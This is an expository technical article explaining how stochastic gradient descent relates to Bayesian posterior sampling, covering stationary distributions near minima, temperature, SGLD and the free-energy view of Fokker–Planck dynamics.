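# Stochastic gradient descent as approximate Bayesian inference

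## What SGD does, what a Bayesian posterior is, and three claims that link them

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. SGD changes them in small steps, each following a rough estimate of the direction that most improves the network's fit to its training examples. The method is more than seventy years old, and *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) still calls it the method of choice for systems from large language models to recommender systems. Textbooks present SGD as optimization, a search for the parameters that fit best. Another description, more common since about 2017, treats SGD as approximate Bayesian inference, in which training draws a parameter setting at random, with probabilities close to those that Bayes' theorem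 assigns.

### The SGD update

Training needs a number that measures how badly the network fits, and researchers call it the loss. For $N$ training examples it is usually an average,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. For a language model, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word or word-fragment that actually came next.

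The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. Computing it exactly takes a pass through all $N$ examples. SGD avoids that cost by picking a small random subset $S_t$ of $B$ examples, a minibatch, at each step $t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\hat g_t, \qquad \hat g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in S_t} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, and the batch size is $B$. The difference $\hat g_t - \nabla L(\theta_t)$ is the gradient noise. It averages to zero over the random choice of minibatch, and its covariance is about $C(\theta)/B$, where $C(\theta)$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Theorists usually treat the noise as Gaussian. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, checked this for one randomly chosen weight of a small, freshly initialized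 network. The distribution of single-example gradients had two peaks, while the distribution of averages over 30 images already had a single peak and was slightly skewed.

Each step adds noise of variance $\eta^2 C/B$. The number of steps needed to move a given distance downhill is proportional to $1/\eta$, so the variance accumulated over that distance is proportional to $\eta/B$. This ratio later serves as a temperature. The noise is uniform if its variance is the same in all directions and at all points, and uneven otherwise. In real networks it is uneven.

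If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the noise dies out and the parameters settle at a minimum, which may be only a local one, but at a constant rate they keep moving. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that a network's weights typically keep changing after its training loss has levelled off, and that further training produces markedly different parameters. The probability distribution over the parameters can still settle. A distribution that further steps leave unchanged is called a stationary distribution, and the Bayesian reading of SGD began as a conjecture about its shape.

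### From a loss to a posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability density that says how plausible each parameter setting is before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the network with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the observed data $D$; for independent examples it is a product with one factor per example. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior,

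$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

The denominator does not depend on $\theta$ and only makes the probabilities sum to one. Now suppose that the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of its probability, as it is for language models. The sum of the losses, $N L(\theta)$, is then minus the logarithm of the whole likelihood, and so

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\, e^{-N L(\theta)}.$$

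Nothing so far is an approximation. Such a loss and a choice of prior together determine a posterior. The training recipe often already contains the prior. Weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, has the same effect on the formula as a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

Minimizing the loss together with that penalty finds the peak of the posterior, its most probable point. In many dimensions, a random draw from the posterior is usually far from this peak. If the posterior is a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, a typical draw lies about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations away, because hardly any of the volume is close to the centre. With a million parameters, that is a thousand standard deviations. With a flat prior, the loss of a draw exceeds the minimum by $d/(2N)$ on average. The peak also moves under a change of parameters that stretches space unevenly, but the probability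 of a given set of networks stays the same.

To make a prediction for a new input, Bayesians average the predictions of all parameter settings, weighting each by its posterior probability. Computing this integral is infeasible for a large network, so they usually average over settings sampled from the posterior instead, as Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*.

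### Entropy, divergence and temperature

Two quantities serve to compare distributions over parameters. The entropy of a distribution $\rho$,

$$H(\rho) = -\int \rho(\theta)\log\rho(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

measures its spread: doubling the width of a distribution in one direction adds $\log 2$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) = \int \rho(\theta)\log\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

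measures how far $\rho$ is from a reference $\pi$. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. A statement that SGD samples a posterior "approximately" can mean that this divergence is small.

Many results concern a distribution that has the form of the posterior but the wrong width. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power $\beta$, which gives $p(\theta)\,e^{-\beta N L(\theta)}$ up to normalization. At $\beta = 0$ only the prior remains, at $\beta = 1$ we get the ordinary posterior, and as $\beta$ grows the distribution concentrates on the best-fitting parameters. Physicists write the data term as $e^{-L(\theta)/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature, and call a distribution proportional to this factor a Gibbs distribution. Matching the exponents gives $T = 1/(\beta N)$. The online notes *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus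 Posterior* point out that with a flat prior, the ordinary posterior is the Gibbs distribution at temperature $1/N$.

Conventions for the temperature $T$ vary, which can mislead. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) sets $T = 1$ for the ordinary posterior and applies the temperature to both the prior and the likelihood, so a "cold" posterior, with $T < 1$, is sharper than the ordinary one. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) distinguishes this from tempering, which leaves the prior unchanged, and notes that for a Gaussian prior the two differ only in the prior's variance. This matters in practice for weight decay. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive the equilibrium of gradient descent with weight decay of strength $\gamma$ and added uniform noise of variance $D$. The temperature is $D/2$ and the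 prior variance is $D/(2\gamma)$, so increasing the noise also widens the implied prior.

### An algorithm built to sample

One relative of SGD does sample the posterior by design. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, added two terms to the update. In the notation used above, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\hat g_t + \frac{\eta_t}{N}\nabla\log p(\theta_t) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta_t}{N}}\;\xi_t,$$

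where $\xi_t$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. The middle term pulls toward parameters that the prior favours. The last term keeps the parameters from collapsing onto the posterior's peak, and its size is no accident: in the limit of very small steps, the outward diffusion that it causes balances the downhill pull exactly when the parameters follow the posterior.

Small steps matter because minibatch sampling adds unintended noise to the update, on top of the injected noise. The injected noise has variance $2\eta/N$ per step and the minibatch noise has variance $\eta^2 C/B$, so the ratio of minibatch to injected variance is $\eta N C/(2B)$. With 50,000 examples, minibatches of 100 and a single-example gradient variance of 1, the two are equal at a learning rate of 0.004. Well below that rate, the injected noise dominates and the balance holds, while well above it the minibatch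 noise dominates and the algorithm behaves much like ordinary SGD. Smaller steps also reduce the error from replacing continuous motion with discrete jumps.

Shorter steps slow the exploration, because near equilibrium the parameters move by a random walk. Welling and Teh therefore let the learning rates shrink toward zero but require their sum to be infinite, so that the run can still reach every region even late in the process. They demonstrated the method on a small problem with two parameters, 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks. Using minibatches of a single example, they swept through the data 10,000 times, for a total of a million updates, and recovered the posterior very accurately. A run at a fixed rate takes less computation, but Mensch and colleagues note that it converges to a distribution that differs from the posterior, and that removing this bias with shrinking steps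 slows the exploration.

Ordinary SGD omits the injected noise. If its parameters follow anything like a posterior, the minibatch noise must produce that distribution, and nobody chose the size or shape of that noise for this purpose.

### One long run and many runs

"The distribution of SGD" can mean either the share of time that a single long run spends in each region of parameter space, or the share of independent runs that are in each region when training stops. Each independent run has its own random starting point and sequence of minibatches.

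A loss with a single parameter is enough to separate the three claims. Suppose it has two equally deep valleys separated by a high ridge, and one valley has a hundred times the curvature of the other. With a flat prior and a low temperature, the posterior gives the gentle valley ten times the probability of the sharp one, because a valley's width at a given height is proportional to one over the square root of its curvature. If many SGLD runs start, half on each side of the ridge, and stop before any has crossed, half end in each valley. A single run over the same period stays in one valley. Only a run long enough to cross the ridge many times divides its time ten to one, and the typical wait for a crossing grows exponentially with the height of the ridge.

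A process is ergodic if its averages over time equal averages over its stationary distribution, whatever the starting point. Helias and colleagues describe two ways of collecting an ensemble of trained networks, either from many runs or from one run stopped at several moments. The second is valid only after the run has reached equilibrium. The order in which one takes limits also matters. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that taking the training time to infinity and then the noise to zero gives the low-noise limit of the posterior, while removing the noise first can leave training stuck in whichever local minimum it reaches.

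Experiments on networks give mixed results. Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained four copies of VGG16, an image-recognition network, on a standard set of small photographs with a constant learning rate. The weights of the four copies moved through different regions, so time averages over weights depended on the starting point. The running averages of test accuracy still converged to similar values, and the researchers then assumed that time averages of the loss do not depend on the starting point. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that the networks compute similar functions, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different pictures. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that runs from different random starting points reach distinct kinds of function, while samples taken around one solution compute similar functions even when their weights are far apart. By contrast, *Predicting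 the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) reports that the variance of averaged outputs fell with more epochs and more runs at the rate expected of an ergodic process. Whether the two distributions coincide thus depends on the network, the noise and the quantity averaged.

### Three claims

Writers who call SGD Bayesian have at least three different claims in mind.

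**(a) A long run with a constant learning rate samples the posterior near a minimum.** This claim concerns the points that one run visits over time within a single valley. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) gave it its standard form in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. Some later statements are stronger. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the equilibrium of SGD as a tempered posterior, assuming small random minibatches and a gradient covariance that changes slowly with the parameters. However, Smith and Le also require the covariance to be the same in every direction before they identify SGD with a sampler of the Gibbs distribution, and they say that minibatch noise does not meet this requirement.

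**(b) Across many independent runs, SGD ends on each function in proportion to its posterior probability.** The claim is about functions instead of parameters because many parameter settings compute the same function. It does not require any single run to reach equilibrium or sample anything. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, using runs that stopped as soon as they classified every training example correctly.

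**(c) Training lowers a quantity that adds complexity to loss.** Smith and Le give a simple version. Integrate the posterior's unnormalized density over the valley around a minimum $\theta^*$, treat the valley as a quadratic bowl, and take minus the logarithm. Up to small corrections the result is

$$N L(\theta^*) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\frac{\lambda_i}{\alpha},$$

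where $\alpha$ is the inverse variance of a Gaussian prior and the $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of the first two terms at the minimum. A sharp valley pays for its narrowness through the last term, and a broad valley can win against a slightly deeper one. (For minima that are flat to second order in some directions, a different measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient, takes over.) Smith and Le proposed that minibatch noise drives SGD toward valleys where the total is low. In support they trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, as one would expect if too little noise neglects breadth and too much neglects depth. They did not compute the total for that network, so the peak fits the proposal without testing the formula.

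A perfect posterior sampler would satisfy both (a) and (b) and favour the valleys that (c) describes. SGD is not designed to be one, so each claim needs its own evidence. In September 2026, Levine still lists as a central open question whether the Bayesian account of which solutions are favoured applies to gradient descent.

If any of the three claims is true of SGD, it raises the question of whether the stated loss is still the objective of training. On the usual view it is, and a run that hovers above the minimum has fallen short. But a sampler at the posterior's own temperature should hover there, because that is where the posterior's probability lies, and it would have failed if it settled at the minimum. The posterior still depends on the loss, but it also depends on a prior and a temperature that the person who wrote down the loss may never have chosen.

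## The distribution SGD settles into near a minimum

With a constant learning rate, SGD descends toward a minimum and then keeps moving around it. Mandt and colleagues used a calculation of how the parameters spread out near the minimum to find the settings that bring this spread closest to the posterior. A first version of their result appeared in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2016). *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (Seo, 2026) traces the calculation to Georg Pflug's 1986 work, which was about optimization rather than Bayesian inference.

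### Four assumptions and the resulting spread

The loss in this derivation includes the prior. Each example's loss contains a share $-\frac{1}{N}\log p(\theta)$, so the posterior is proportional to $e^{-NL(\theta)}$. With the minimum placed at $\theta = 0$, Mandt and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian with covariance $C(\theta)/B$. The central limit theorem suggests this for an average over $B$ examples.
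2. The covariance is the same matrix $C$ everywhere the run goes, which is plausible if the run stays in a small region.
3. The steps are so small that a continuous motion can stand in for them.
4. In that region the loss is quadratic, $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\theta^\top A\,\theta$ plus a constant. The Hessian $A$, the matrix of second derivatives, has only positive eigenvalues.

Under these assumptions SGD becomes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Physicists use the same process to describe a particle in a fluid, which a spring pulls toward a resting point while molecules knock it about:

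$$d\theta = -\eta A\,\theta\,dt + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}}\,C^{1/2}\,dW.$$

One unit of time is one SGD step, and $dW$ stands for the increments of a random walk. The stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum, so we only need to find its covariance $\Sigma$.

A single step multiplies $\theta$ by $(I - \eta A)$ and adds noise of covariance $\eta^2 C/B$. In the stationary state the step must leave the covariance as it was:

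$$\Sigma = (I-\eta A)\,\Sigma\,(I-\eta A) + \frac{\eta^2}{B}\,C.$$

Multiplying out and dividing by $\eta$ gives $\Sigma A + A\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{B}C + \eta A\Sigma A$. The last term vanishes in the continuous-time limit, which leaves

$$\Sigma A + A\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C.$$

In a single direction with curvature $a$ and noise variance $c$, the stationary variance is $\eta c/(2Ba)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ is the batch size (Mandt and colleagues write $\epsilon$ and $S$). A higher learning rate or noisier gradients widen the distribution, while larger batches or higher curvature narrow it.

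For the same quadratic loss, the posterior is also a Gaussian centred on the minimum, with covariance $A^{-1}/N$. Its shape depends only on the curvature. SGD's distribution can have a different shape because it also depends on the noise.

### Tuning SGD to match the posterior

Mandt and colleagues measure the mismatch by the KL divergence from SGD's distribution $q$ to the posterior $p$. For two Gaussians with a common centre in $d$ dimensions, it is

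$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[N\,\mathrm{Tr}(A\Sigma) - \log\det(NA) - \log\det\Sigma - d\right].$$

Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives $\mathrm{Tr}(A\Sigma) = \frac{\eta}{2B}\mathrm{Tr}(C)$. Since $\Sigma$ is proportional to $\eta/B$, its log-determinant is $d\log(\eta/B)$ plus a constant. The divergence therefore depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through their ratio, and it is smallest at

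$$\eta^* = 2\,\frac{B}{N}\,\frac{d}{\mathrm{Tr}(C)}.$$

On average, the loss of SGD's parameters exceeds the minimum by $\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(A\Sigma) = \eta\,\mathrm{Tr}(C)/(4B)$, and the loss of a posterior draw exceeds it by $d/(2N)$. The best learning rate, $\eta^*$, makes these two amounts equal, but the distributions can still have different shapes.

To correct the shape as well, one can replace the single learning rate with a matrix $H$, called a preconditioner, that multiplies every gradient. The covariance equation then reads $HA\Sigma + \Sigma AH = HCH/B$. Inserting the posterior covariance $A^{-1}/N$ for $\Sigma$ turns the left side into $2H/N$, and the equation holds for

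$$H^* = \frac{2B}{N}\,C^{-1}.$$

This preconditioner takes short steps in directions where the gradient is noisy. Under the four assumptions, SGD with $H^*$ samples the posterior exactly.

The full matrix is impractical for large models, since it has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Mandt and colleagues therefore also derive the best diagonal version, which gives parameter $k$ the learning rate $2B/(N C_{kk})$. Another obstacle is that $C$ has no inverse when a network has more parameters than training examples, because the covariance of $N$ gradients has rank at most $N-1$. Mandt and colleagues assume that $C$ has full rank and suggest that adding a little uniform noise could ensure this.

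Momentum, a common addition to SGD, carries a fraction $1-\mu$ of each update over into the next one. The only change to the covariance equation is that $\eta/(\mu B)$ replaces $\eta/B$. With the usual fraction of 0.9, all variances are ten times as large as without momentum, and the distribution keeps its shape. The learning rate that best matches the posterior is therefore one tenth as large.

### An example with two directions

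Suppose there are $N = 1000$ examples, batches of $B = 10$, and two parameters with curvatures 1 and 10, so that $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$. The posterior variances are $1/1000 = 0.001$ in the flat direction and $1/10{,}000 = 0.0001$ in the sharp one.

| | Learning rate | Variance, flat direction | Variance, sharp direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | – | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| SGD, $C = I$ | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
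| SGD, $C = A$ | 0.0036 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |
| SGD, $C = A$, preconditioned | 0.02 and 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

If the noise is uniform, with $C$ equal to the identity, the best learning rate is $2 \times 0.01 \times 2/2 = 0.02$ and SGD matches both posterior variances. If $C = A$, the gradient is noisier in the sharp direction, the best rate drops to $0.04/11 \approx 0.0036$, and both SGD variances are about 0.00018. That is 5.5 times too small in the flat direction and 1.8 times too large in the sharp one. Changing the learning rate scales both variances by the same factor, so no single rate can match both posterior variances.

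The case $C = A$ is standard in statistical theory. If the data really come from the model and are plentiful, the covariance of the single-example gradients equals the Hessian. SGD's covariance is then $\frac{\eta}{2B}I$, which is the same in every direction regardless of the curvature. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* derives this result and then identifies the distribution with a Gibbs distribution, although the two agree only if the curvature is also the same in every direction. In the notes' simulation, SGD fits the mean and the logarithm of the width of a normal distribution to 200 data points, and the plots show a close match with the posterior. The curvatures in that problem are about 1 and 2, so the covariance equation predicts that SGD's variance for the second parameter is twice the posterior's, a gap that is easy to miss in a density plot.

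Mandt and colleagues show that when $C = A$, averaging the parameters over a full pass through the data, which takes $N/B$ steps, gives averages with nearly the posterior's covariance, provided the learning rate is high enough. In the two-direction example with a rate of 0.1, averages over 100 steps have variances of about 0.0009 and 0.0001. Each pass yields one independent posterior draw. They argue that no sampler relying only on stochastic gradients can do substantially better, because averaging already locates the minimum as precisely as the number of processed examples allows.

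### Tests on regression problems

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on linear and logistic regression, whose losses have a single minimum. For linear regression, they used 4,898 wines with 11 features and 45,730 protein structures with 8 features. For logistic regression, they used 245,057 samples from a skin-recognition dataset with 3 features. They set the learning rates using their formulas, and the measured covariance of SGD's parameters agreed very well with the covariance equation.

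They also estimated the KL divergence between each method's distribution and the posterior, after approximating both by Gaussians:

| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, single learning rate | 18.7 | 1000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, one rate per parameter | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 478.1 | 5.74 |

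Black-box variational inference, the method in the last row, fits a simple distribution directly to the posterior. Plain SGD did better on two of the three datasets, but on the wine and protein data it was still far from the posterior, even at its best learning rate. The full preconditioner removed most of the gap. The theory thus predicted SGD's distribution well, including its poor match with the posterior. Mandt and colleagues conclude that the choice of preconditioner matters more than the artificial noise that methods such as SGLD inject.

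Averaging also worked on artificial data that satisfied the assumptions, with 10,000 examples and 10 parameters. It reached a stable estimate of the posterior variances much faster than SGLD, though its estimates of the smallest variances were slightly biased. None of these experiments involved a neural network.

### Temperature as learning rate over batch size

If the noise is uniform, with $C = \sigma^2 I$, the covariance equation gives $\Sigma = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}A^{-1}$. SGD's stationary distribution is then the Gibbs distribution $e^{-L(\theta)/T}$ with temperature

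$$T = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2B}.$$

Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves this distribution unchanged. The posterior has temperature $1/N$, so SGD samples it only if $\eta = 2B/(N\sigma^2)$. At any other rate, SGD samples a broader or narrower Gibbs distribution.

When the noise is not uniform across directions, no single temperature describes the spread. In the two-direction example with $C = A$, the spread in the flat direction corresponds to a temperature of 0.00018 and the spread in the sharp direction to one of 0.0018. The posterior's temperature, 0.001, lies between them.

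Smith and Le describe the same dependence with a "noise scale" $g = \eta(N/B - 1)$, which is about $\eta N/B$ for small batches. The factor $N$ appears because they work with the sum of the losses instead of the average. Their derivation also holds away from a minimum, because they let the noise covariance vary with the parameters and use $g$ only as its multiplier. If some noise scale gives the best test accuracy, the best batch size should be proportional to the learning rate and the number of training examples. With momentum, it should also be proportional to $1/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the momentum coefficient.

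Smith and Le checked these predictions on their digit-recognition network, which has one hidden layer of 800 units. The batch size that gave the best test accuracy grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the size of the training set once that exceeded about 20,000. It also followed the momentum rule closely. A run kept at the posterior's temperature would obey the same proportionalities, because it needs $B = \eta N\sigma^2/2$, but so would a run kept at ten times that temperature. Smith and Le did not compare the temperature at the best batch size with $1/N$. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that $\eta/B$ controls the effect of the noise, but much weaker evidence that the best setting is the Bayesian one.

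Ordinary training settings can give SGD a temperature far from the posterior's. With a million training examples, batches of 100 and a gradient variance of $\sigma^2 = 1$, the learning rate that matches the posterior is 0.0002 without momentum. Smith and Le's tuning recipe starts at a learning rate of 0.1 with a momentum coefficient of 0.9, which in this example gives a temperature 5,000 times the posterior's. The recipe then adjusts the settings by validation accuracy, as practitioners generally do. To make SGD sample the posterior, practitioners would have to measure the gradient noise and set the learning rate accordingly. Otherwise SGD samples a different distribution, determined by the chosen learning rate and batch size.

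### The four assumptions in deep networks

Researchers have disagreed about the assumption that SGD's gradient noise is Gaussian. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, found heavy-tailed noise in every setting they tried, meaning that very large deviations are far more common than under a Gaussian. They proposed a model in which such deviations make the parameters jump from narrow minima into wide ones. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, used formal statistical tests and found that the entries of a gradient, compared across parameters, usually have power-law heavy tails, but the noise from minibatch sampling usually does not.

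The stationary distribution can be nearly Gaussian even if the noise in each step is not. Seo proves this for smooth losses whose curvature stays above a positive bound, with bounded noise that may be correlated from step to step. The distribution's width is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$, while its distance from the predicted Gaussian is at most proportional to $\eta$. (Distance here means how far, on average, probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.) The effect of a disturbance lasts roughly $1/\eta$ steps, so the parameters reflect the summed noise of about that many steps, and such a sum is close to Gaussian. The proof still assumes a constant covariance, because Seo's noise does not depend on the parameters.

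**Small steps.** For a quadratic loss in one dimension, the variance is known without the continuous-time approximation. In the notation used here, *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) derives the value

$$\frac{\eta c}{Ba\,(2-\eta a)}.$$

This variance is $2/(2-\eta a)$ times the continuous-time value. In the example with uniform noise, the true variance is therefore 11 percent larger than the posterior's in the sharp direction and 1 percent larger in the flat direction. As $\eta a$ approaches 2, the variance grows without limit. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) concludes from earlier experiments that, at typical batch sizes, the learning rate with the best test accuracy is still low enough for the noise-scale analysis to hold.

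The same paper excludes networks with batch normalization, a layer that rescales signals using statistics of the current minibatch. With this layer, the gradient for one example depends on the other examples in the batch, and the formula for the noise no longer applies. Normalization also changes the temperature. In many such networks, multiplying the weights by a constant does not change the output, so the effective step size depends on the length of the weight vector. Gradient noise lengthens the vector and weight decay shortens it until the two balance. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) find in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* that, if the noise is uniform, the temperature at this balance grows with the square root of the product of the learning rate and the weight decay.

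The assumption that the gradient noise has constant covariance fails most clearly when a network can fit every training example perfectly. At a minimum where it does, the gradient of each example's loss is zero, so there is no gradient noise. SGD with a small enough learning rate then converges to a single point, while the posterior remains spread out.

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, observed both kinds of behaviour in image-recognition networks. They trained a small network that could not fit all its data and a larger one that could, using many fixed learning rates and 1.6 million steps per run. They estimated the temperature as the change in average loss per unit change in entropy, which equals $T$ for a Gibbs distribution. In the small network, the temperature stayed positive and rose steadily with the learning rate. The large network behaved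 similarly at moderate rates, but at low rates its loss and entropy kept falling and its temperature decayed toward zero. The entropy estimates are rough because the networks have too many parameters to estimate it accurately. All runs used the same batch size. Sadrtdinov and colleagues point out that many large models today are trained on too much data to memorize all of it, and for them the noise persists.

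Minima of deep networks are typically degenerate, meaning that the curvature is zero in some directions. If there is noise in such a direction, the covariance equation has no solution, because nothing in the quadratic model pulls the parameters back. The actual loss may still rise in that direction, but more slowly at first. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee, 2026) proves that for convex losses that grow like the $m$-th power of the distance from the minimum, the width of the stationary distribution is proportional to $\eta^{1/m}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and its shape is generally not Gaussian for $m > 2$. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the width is on the order of 0.01 for a quadratic minimum and 0.1 for a quartic one. The paper's bound on the time needed to approach this distribution also increases, from about $1/\eta$ steps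 for a quadratic minimum to about $1/\eta^{m-1}$ for larger $m$.

A flat minimum alone does not make SGD's distribution differ from the posterior. In one dimension with constant noise, the stationary distribution of the continuous-time process is a Gibbs distribution whatever the shape of the valley, and the learning rate that matches it to the posterior is the same as before. The problem is harder with several dimensions and changing noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* includes a simulation of this kind, in which SGD fits a mixture of two normal distributions with an unknown mixing weight and an unknown position for one of them. The best-fitting values are 0.49 and 0.14, but SGD's parameters average 0.31 and 0.20, so a Gaussian centred on the minimum is plainly wrong. The posterior averages, 0.34 and 0.24, are much closer to SGD's. The notes also report predicted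 variances about ten times too large, but their formula omits the learning rate of 0.1, and including it removes most of the discrepancy.

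## Free energy: sampling as optimization over distributions

When the gradient noise is uniform, SGD settles into the Gibbs distribution. This distribution is the exact solution of a minimization problem that optimizes a distribution over parameters instead of a single parameter setting.

### The Gibbs distribution as a minimizer

The quantity to minimize is the distributional free energy,

$$F(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_\rho[L] - T\,H(\rho).$$

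The free energy is low when $\rho$ favours parameters with low loss, and also when $\rho$ is spread out. The temperature $T$ sets how much weight spread has relative to low loss. In physics, a system held at fixed temperature and volume minimizes the same expression, with energy in place of loss.

Let $\pi(\theta) = e^{-L(\theta)/T}/Z$ be the Gibbs distribution, where $Z = \int e^{-L(\theta)/T}d\theta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Since $\log\pi = -L/T - \log Z$, the KL divergence from $\rho$ to $\pi$ is

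$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) = -H(\rho) + \frac{1}{T}\mathbb{E}_\rho[L] + \log Z.$$

Multiplying by $T$ and rearranging gives

$$F(\rho) = T\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) - T\log Z.$$

The last term does not depend on $\rho$, and the divergence is zero only if $\rho = \pi$. The Gibbs distribution is therefore the only minimizer, and the minimum is $-T\log Z$. This is Gibbs' variational principle, which *Gradient Flows as Optimal Controlled Evolutions* (2025) uses as the starting point for a theory of how distributions evolve.

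A quadratic loss with one parameter shows the trade-off between low average loss and high entropy. If $L = \frac{1}{2}a\theta^2$ and $\rho$ is a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ centred on the minimum, then $F = \frac{1}{2}as^2 - T\log s$ plus a constant, and $F$ is smallest when $s^2 = T/a$. Halving $s$ from that value lowers the average loss by $0.375\,T$ but also lowers the entropy term $T\log s$ by $0.693\,T$, so $F$ rises by $0.318\,T$. Doubling $s$ instead raises the entropy term by $0.693\,T$ and the average loss by $1.5\,T$, so $F$ rises by $0.807\,T$.

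The proof holds for a loss of any shape, as long as $Z$ is finite. Even if the loss has thousands of local minima, $F$ has only one, because it is a strictly convex function of $\rho$. It is strictly convex because mixing two different distributions averages their expected losses but gives an entropy higher than the average of their entropies.

### Steepest descent on the free energy

So far this describes only where the process ends. To describe the path, it is convenient to let one unit of time stand for $1/\eta$ steps instead of a single step. With uniform noise, the continuous-time version of SGD is then

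$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW,$$

and the density $\rho$ of many independent runs obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot(\rho\,\nabla L) + T\,\nabla^2\rho.$$

The first term moves probability downhill and the second spreads it out. Helias and colleagues derive the equation from the statistics of a single short step. They then set the net probability flow to zero everywhere, $\rho\nabla L + T\nabla\rho = 0$, and solve for the stationary distribution, which is the Gibbs distribution.

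Physicists already knew that $F$ can only fall along solutions of this equation. In *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998) proved the stronger result that at each instant $\rho$ moves in the direction in which $F$ falls most steeply.

Defining "steepest" requires a measure of distance between distributions, and they use the Wasserstein distance. Its square is the smallest average of $|X-Y|^2$ over all ways of pairing $X$, drawn from the first distribution, with $Y$, drawn from the second. Shifting a distribution by one unit moves it a Wasserstein distance of one, however narrow it is.

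The theorem works with small jumps in time. From the current distribution $\rho_{k-1}$, choose the next one to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(\rho_{k-1},\rho)^2 + h\,F(\rho),$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $h$ is the length of the jump. Replacing $\rho$ with a point and $W$ with ordinary distance gives a standard form of gradient descent, in which the slope at the end of the step determines the step. Jordan and colleagues show that each jump has exactly one solution, and that as $h$ shrinks the sequence of solutions converges to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation.

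The main step of the proof is to nudge the minimizer slightly along an arbitrary flow and require that the total not improve to first order. This yields the average displacement of the probability at each point. Divided by $h$, it becomes a velocity,

$$v = -\nabla L - T\,\nabla\log\rho.$$

Probability flows toward lower loss and away from regions of high probability density. The free energy falls at the rate $\mathbb{E}_\rho|v|^2$, where $v$ is the velocity of this flow. The rate is zero only at the Gibbs distribution.

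A direct calculation confirms the theorem for the one-parameter bowl. The Wasserstein distance between two centred Gaussians is the difference between their widths, so steepest descent on $F = \frac{1}{2}as^2 - T\log s$ gives $ds/dt = -as + T/s$. The variance $s^2$ therefore changes at the rate $-2as^2 + 2T$, the same rate obtained directly from the noisy dynamics.

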